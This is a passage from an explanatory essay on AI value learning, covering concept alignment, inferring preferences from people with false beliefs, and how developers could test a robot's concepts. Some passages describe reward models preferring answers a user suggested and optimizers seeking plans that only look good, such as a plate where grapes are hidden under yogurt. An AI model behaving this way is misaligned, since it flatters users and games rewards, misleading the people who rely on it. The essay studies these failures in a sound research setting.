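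These results are probably the most dated of all, because the models came out in 2024 and early 2025 and some of the failures were already shrinking. In a separate test, models judged whether examples they had just written fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, about 2 percent. But when o3-mini wrote, answered and graded its own questions, about a third of its grades were wrong, so a model can be consistent about its own examples and still apply a concept badly. These rates are weak evidence about models in use in late 2026, but the method would work on any of them.

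### From having a concept to being rewarded for using it

People can use language to point directly at concepts. In 2024, Andi Peng and colleagues proposed *language-guided abstraction* for robots. A person describes a task, a language model selects the features of the scene that matter to it, and the robot learns from demonstrations with everything else masked out. Given the request "bring me my coffee", a language model could list the cup's tilt and its distance from people and electronics. A few varied demonstrations could then show that this woman doesn't care how close the cup is to electronics. She wouldn't have to record a feature trace, and nobody would have to write the list of features by hand. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule a household robot needs.

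Demonstrations can't teach a robot about a feature that the language model has masked. Told to put away the plates, the model might keep their size and shape and mask the rest. It almost certainly has the concept of keeping meat and dairy apart, but the instruction doesn't mention it. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap between what models can rate when asked and what they mention on their own. Adding "the cook keeps kosher" would probably fix the problem, if the person giving the instruction thought to say it.

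Learning from comparisons has a different weakness, which having many concepts can make worse. A model that has the concept of a choking hazard also has the concept of what looks safe to a parent. Suppose that in 2 of 200 comparisons, a plate looks safer because its grapes are hidden under yogurt, and the parent, who can't see them, prefers it. If she picks the plate that fits whichever criterion she uses nine times in ten, each of these two choices is nine times as likely if she judges by looks as it is if she judges by actual safety. Even if the other 198 comparisons fit both concepts equally well, the model ends up favoring "looks safe" by 81 to 1, and more data of the same kind would increase those odds. A cruder model with only one concept of safety couldn't make this mistake.

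A reward can also underuse a concept the model has. This was measured in the stronger reward models that could pick out a correct answer but preferred a wrong one because the user had suggested it. Rane and colleagues point out more generally that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. Their example is an image classifier that applied the word "wolf" to the snow in the background. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot whose stated plan shows an understanding of the task but whose movements contradict the plan. They list this as a type of risk and don't report how often it happens.

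The optimistic argument does little to address the problem of optimization, because Cross and colleagues' theorems apply even to an agent that cares about every feature people care about. Pretraining might still help indirectly, because a model that needs less preference data to find the right features can use more of the data to learn their weights.

### What one person noticed on one morning

A model that meets all four conditions has every human concept, applies each correctly, and learns rewards that depend on the right concepts however hard it optimizes. Its concepts include unlocked doors and people who overlook them. But when it observes Alice walk past an unlocked door and buy fast food, it still has to infer whether she overlooked the door.

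Pretraining should help, because it can teach the model roughly how common each construal is. But the right probability depends on facts about Alice. In the worked example, she chooses her favorite 95 percent of the time when she sees both places. We start with even odds about which one she prefers. If she has lived nearby for years and the chance that she missed the bakery's door is only 5 percent, her visit to the other place leaves a 9 percent chance that she prefers the bakery. If she moved in yesterday and the chance that she missed the door is 90 percent, there is a 48 percent chance that she prefers the bakery. A model may know how often newcomers overlook doors, but general knowledge doesn't include when Alice moved in, or that a resident of ten years was looking at her phone.

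A learner that knows what a person believes must also use that knowledge to interpret her behavior. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave small open models stories with questions about what a character knew or felt and what the character would do next. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4 percent of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9 percent of those about behavior. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was consistently predicting something else, perhaps what a fully informed person would do. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person is fully informed.

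A value learner with this failing would infer the wrong reward even after it had recognized the person's false belief.

Llama recovered much of the loss when given help. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behavior to 63.2 percent, and briefly training it further on an answered question raised it to 69.7 percent. Putting an answered question in the prompt also improved its predictions of behavior, but lowered its accuracy on judging the character's actions from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. GPT-4o had improved in a similar way in the study of the diner and the three restaurants. Saxena and colleagues tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and much larger ones may not need a reminder.

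A language model has an advantage over every learner in the grid worlds because it can ask Alice whether she knew the door was unlocked. If she truthfully says yes, the chance that she prefers the bakery falls to 5 percent. If she says no, the chance is 50 percent, and the model has to ask her about the coffee.

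## Measuring concept agreement, and whether it has to come first

If a helper can ask Alice about the door, it can find out what she noticed while it is still learning what she likes. Some researchers think the concepts have to come first. In 2023 Rane and colleagues called concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment and concluded that without it "it may often be impossible to achieve value alignment". A year later, in *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues wrote that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Their example is an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who mean such different things by "motion" that they would struggle to agree on which questions are worth studying.

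*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) likewise makes compatible representations of the world the first task of AI alignment, ahead of values. "Prerequisite" could mean at least three things here:

1. A learner can't infer a person's values correctly unless it shares the person's concepts.
2. Developers should align concepts at an earlier stage than values.
3. Nobody should trust learned values until someone has checked that the concepts agree.

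A system could learn concepts and values at the same time and still need a test of concept agreement before it acts on its own. Similarly, a student driver learns the rules of the road and how to use the pedals together, but has to pass a test before driving alone.

### Inferring values without sharing concepts

The 2023 experiment counts against the claim about inference, because the joint learner did not start with any demonstrator's construal of the notches and only required the true one to be on its list.

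A learner that shared Alice's concepts would also be a poor helper. The table compares three learners that watch her three walks in the worked example and then guide her on map 2, where the bakery is behind an unlocked door.

| What the learner assumes | What it concludes | Where it takes her on map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice knows about every unlocked door | She prefers fast food (95%) | Fast food |
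| No doors are unlocked, as Alice believes | She prefers the bakery (95%) | Fast food, the only place it thinks she can reach |
| The doors are unlocked, but Alice may not know | She prefers the bakery (91%) | The bakery |

The second learner has adopted Alice's concepts and does infer her taste. But it has no more information about the courtyard than she does, so it could not explain why a neighbor would walk straight through the door. The third learner has the information Alice lacks and also models her as lacking it.

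Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a 16th-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. They expect the two to have trouble expressing their values to each other or learning from an experiment they watch together. That seems right about the alchemist, who couldn't watch the chemist make a semiconductor and infer what she wants, because he has no concept of one. But the chemist could watch him heat lead and infer that he wants gold, as long as she knows he thinks lead can turn into gold, even though she doesn't think so herself.

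Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give this asymmetry a precise form. They start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it anyway. A learner that knew what they believed could credit the reward to grasping. In the model, a person's rating is a sum over features:

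rating = sum of ( how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she likes it )

Nobody has a list of a real person's features, so Lang and Forré ask how closely the learner's list must match hers. They prove that it only has to *cover* hers, meaning that it can represent every set of values and ratings that her features allow. It does if weighted sums of the learner's features can reproduce hers in a way that is consistent with what she believes about each thing she sees.

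Suppose a cook counts the plates in the wrong cupboard. A robot that separately counts meat plates among the dairy and dairy plates among the meat can reproduce her count by adding its two numbers. But a robot that has only the total can't represent a cook who minds one kind of mistake more than the other.

Finer features need more evidence. Similarly, the annotator's scores couldn't distinguish a real fix from a hidden failure until she also saw a test report. A thousand features could require her reactions to a thousand independent combinations of them. Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and they leave the experiments to others.

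The claim about inference therefore holds only in a weaker form. A learner must be able to represent the distinctions that affect a person's choices, which the kitchen robot with one category for plates can't do. The learner doesn't have to agree with the person about other distinctions. Even complete agreement wouldn't reveal the person's values, since two neighbors who know every door in town may still like different coffee.

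People seem to manage with imperfect agreement too. In *Avoiding Conflict*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) question the common view that speakers understand each other because growing up in one community gives them similar concepts. They cite an earlier study of theirs in which people's similarity ratings for pairs of words agreed at only 0.44 to 0.63, depending on the category. They then built statistical models of word meaning from different collections of text, to stand in for speakers with different experiences, and could often bring two models closer together by using dimensions that didn't match. This is only suggestive, because the models don't hold conversations. But it fits with *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings across the population, and found that most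 people wrongly assume others share theirs.

### Whether concepts have to come earlier

Alice's three walks revealed her construal and her taste together, so neither had to be inferred first. Evidence about values also often reveals a concept mismatch. For example, an adult who divides juice equally learns from a child's complaint that the child has a different idea of "more." The adult would miss this clue by refusing to discuss fairness until they agreed about volume.

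Rane and colleagues (2024) similarly describe agreement as something people keep adjusting while they talk, and they want AI systems to adjust too. That is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that concept agreement must come first. The robot experiments supported teaching features first when many tasks would reuse them, but not for every task. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* also accepts that current training on human feedback works where representations already match, so a separate first stage is necessary only where they don't.

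The better argument for starting with concepts is that some systems act while they learn. If a household helper needs fifty complaints to work out what its owner objects to, the owner has to put up with fifty mistakes.

### Human-like similarity and learning values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether systems that represent actions as people do learn values faster and with less harm. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were to one another. Another 200 each scored the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and loyalty.

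The researchers also compared similarities from 20 language models with people's across all 1,225 pairs of actions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model's similarities differed considerably from people's.

A simple learning program then used one model's similarities, which stayed fixed, to represent the actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received roughly the average human score for that action. If stealing the quarter scored badly, the program lowered its estimate for similar actions. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. For five of the ten values, the table shows how strongly a model's agreement with people correlated with the program's average score.

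| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Agreement helped on new actions for nine of the ten values. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty is the exception because people find different things hard. They report no significant effect for difficulty, although its correlation of −0.24 is as large in magnitude as the positive correlation for enjoyability.

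The results on harm are less clear. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, programs with more human-like similarities chose *more* actions scoring below 50 while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these programs were choosing actions just under the cutoff and far fewer of the worst ones. This is a reasonable defense, although Wynn and colleagues set the cutoff themselves.

Most of the published correlations have p-values below 0.0001, including some correlations as small as 0.13. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 would be indistinguishable from chance, so the calculation must have counted repeated runs of each model as separate data. The overall pattern across values is the reliable part of the result.

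Another experiment gives better evidence of causation. The researchers gradually blended human similarities into each model's own, and the programs improved as the human share grew. In 1,000 rounds with new actions, a program using only human similarities chose an immoral action about 18 times, while one that judged actions similar if their descriptions were of similar length did so 438 times.

But human similarity ratings also reflect moral judgments. Someone comparing the theft of a quarter with the unpaid taxi ride probably notices that both are wrong. Human-like similarities may therefore have helped the program partly by giving it people's moral judgments. In the paper's simulated experiments, the researchers computed the correct similarities directly from the morality scores, so those similarities contained only moral information.

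Nine chat models did the same task from written instructions and almost never chose an immoral action. Their agreement with people had a correlation of only 0.10 with their average score. Wynn and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to a ceiling effect, since developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences.

Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. Two of them, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, had earlier called such representations a prerequisite for value alignment in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, citing a 2023 version of the same study. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because a trend across 20 models doesn't show that learning fails below some level of agreement. In the simulations, using the similarities between actions was worse than learning about each action separately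 when agreement fell below a certain level, but a learner could ignore similarities that bad.

### When disagreement does little harm

Sucholutsky and Griffiths's alchemist paper also found that more agreement isn't always better. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to a horse than to a tiger?" The student interprets each answer using its own sense of similarity, which gives the opposite answer with probability ε. Each answer then carries this many bits of useful information:

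1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

If they disagree on 10 percent of questions, each answer carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 answers to get as much information as one perfect answer would give. At 30 percent it needs about 8.4. At 50 percent the answers carry no information. At 90 percent they carry 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can reverse them. Learning speed plotted against agreement should therefore form a U.

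To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. Models with high or low agreement learned new categories from a few examples better than models in the middle. A model's distance from average agreement explained about 20 percent of the variation in how well it learned from one example per category. The same pattern appeared on images unlike the models' training data. The table shows accuracy for the five models with the highest agreement, the five nearest the average and the five with the lowest.

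| Test images | Highest agreement | Average | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These are large gaps, but five models is a small group, and models of the same design tended to cluster. Every model in one family, BEiT, had very low agreement and learned well from few examples, but its design might explain this better than its low agreement does. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50 percent disagreement, whereas the researchers measured distance from the average model. Their data show a U but don't establish that reversed answers cause it.

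Agreement was also a weaker predictor for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure agreement. None of these tasks involved values, so the U-shaped relationship is only an analogy for value learning.

The most useful part of the analogy is the student who reverses the answers. That student's concepts are very different from the teacher's, but the student learns well by knowing how the two are related. The chemist can learn about the alchemist in the same way. The measures in both studies can't detect this kind of knowledge, because they compare a system's own similarities with people's. A learner that knew every unlocked door and predicted perfectly which ones Alice would miss could score worse than a learner that knew only the doors she knows about.

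In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of similarity measure matters. They collected 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, and tested how this changed the models' adherence to other values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one affected the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). The similarity between a model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45 out of a best possible score of about 0.89.

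The study compares values within models, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. But it suggests that comparing definitions would be a poor way to check agreement. Mancoridis and colleagues found the same for concepts that models could define but misapplied.

### Whether to trust learned values before a check

The claim about trust is the strongest of the three. A learner that overlooks Alice's ignorance becomes more confident as it collects more data, so neither its confidence nor the amount of data reveals the error. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the learning process.

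That evidence doesn't always have to concern concepts, but could come from testing the values directly, as when a developer brings Alice a pastry and watches her reaction. This works when the person can recognize a good outcome and a mistake would do little harm. It doesn't work for the annotator who can't distinguish a real fix from a hidden failure, because she would approve of the wrong outcome for the same reason she approved of it during training. In that case someone has to find out what she noticed. Checking concepts is also worthwhile when trying the outcome would be dangerous, as with the toddler and the grapes.

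Rane and colleagues ask for tools to measure and stress-test concept agreement. The standard they propose is what one person could reasonably expect another to understand, but they leave the test to future work.

### A check that developers could run

Suppose developers want to check the concepts of a robot that puts away dishes for the observant Jewish cook. They first have to list the distinctions that matter and decide whose version of them counts. Marti and colleagues' results suggest that the developers shouldn't rely on their own idea of what a word like "clean" means, so they should compare the robot's distinctions with those of this cook, or of people who keep kitchens like hers. The check has three parts.

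One test uses pairs of objects that differ in one respect. The developers show the cook two white plates, identical except that one is marked for meat and the other for dairy, and ask where each belongs. They then check whether the robot's reward changes as her answers do. They also need pairs that differ in something she doesn't care about, such as the pattern on the rim, because otherwise a robot that reacted to every difference would pass.

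*Questions about what she noticed.* If the cook puts a dairy plate with the meat plates, the developers need to know whether she saw the mark. Asking "did you see that this one is for dairy?" would give the answer away, so they should start with an open question, such as what she thinks the plate is for. The robot has to predict her answer, which it can do correctly even when it has identified the plate as dairy and she has not. The developers then tell her about the mark and see whether she moves the plate.

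*Changed situations.* If all her meat plates are blue, the robot may have learned to sort by color, and a blue dairy plate would expose this. Wynn and colleagues found that agreement about how new actions resemble familiar ones predicted performance on new actions better than agreement about the familiar ones alone (0.77 versus 0.50 for morality). So the developers should include many comparisons between her usual plates and things she has never had to sort, such as a guest's lunchbox.

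They should run these tests on the trained robot's reward and choices, because a model can have a concept that doesn't affect its reward. They should also repeat some questions to measure how consistent the cook is. If she makes mistakes on 5 percent of cases, even a robot with exactly her concepts will disagree with her about 15 times in 300.

### What 300 cases without a disagreement establish

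Suppose the cook never slips and the robot agrees with her on all 300 cases. If the true rate of disagreement were p, this result would have probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives p = 0.00994, so the 95 percent upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1 percent. A single disagreement would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases with no disagreements.

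The bound assumes that the cases are independent and that the developers drew them at random from the situations the robot will face. Three hundred variations on ten plates would establish much less. The bound is also an average over all the distinctions tested. If the cases covered ten distinctions with 30 cases each, the upper bound for any one distinction would be about 9.5 percent, and the robot could still be wrong about the distinction she cares about most.

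A bigger problem is that a robot that optimizes doesn't choose its situations at random. Suppose it misjudges one plan in a thousand and gives those plans very high scores. A random sample of 300 plans has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. But if the robot compares 10,000 plans before acting, it will misjudge about ten and choose one of those because they score highest. The thin spike of reward that Cross and colleagues constructed is an example of this problem. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make a related point about images that fool a model, which can be thought of as images chosen to maximize the model's disagreement with people.

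The developers should therefore also test the plans that the robot ranks highest. They could have it search for the best plan in each of several hundred kitchens. They could then show the cook what each plan would do, including anything she might miss, and count how often she objects. They would have to repeat this after each round of training, because training changes which plans score highest.
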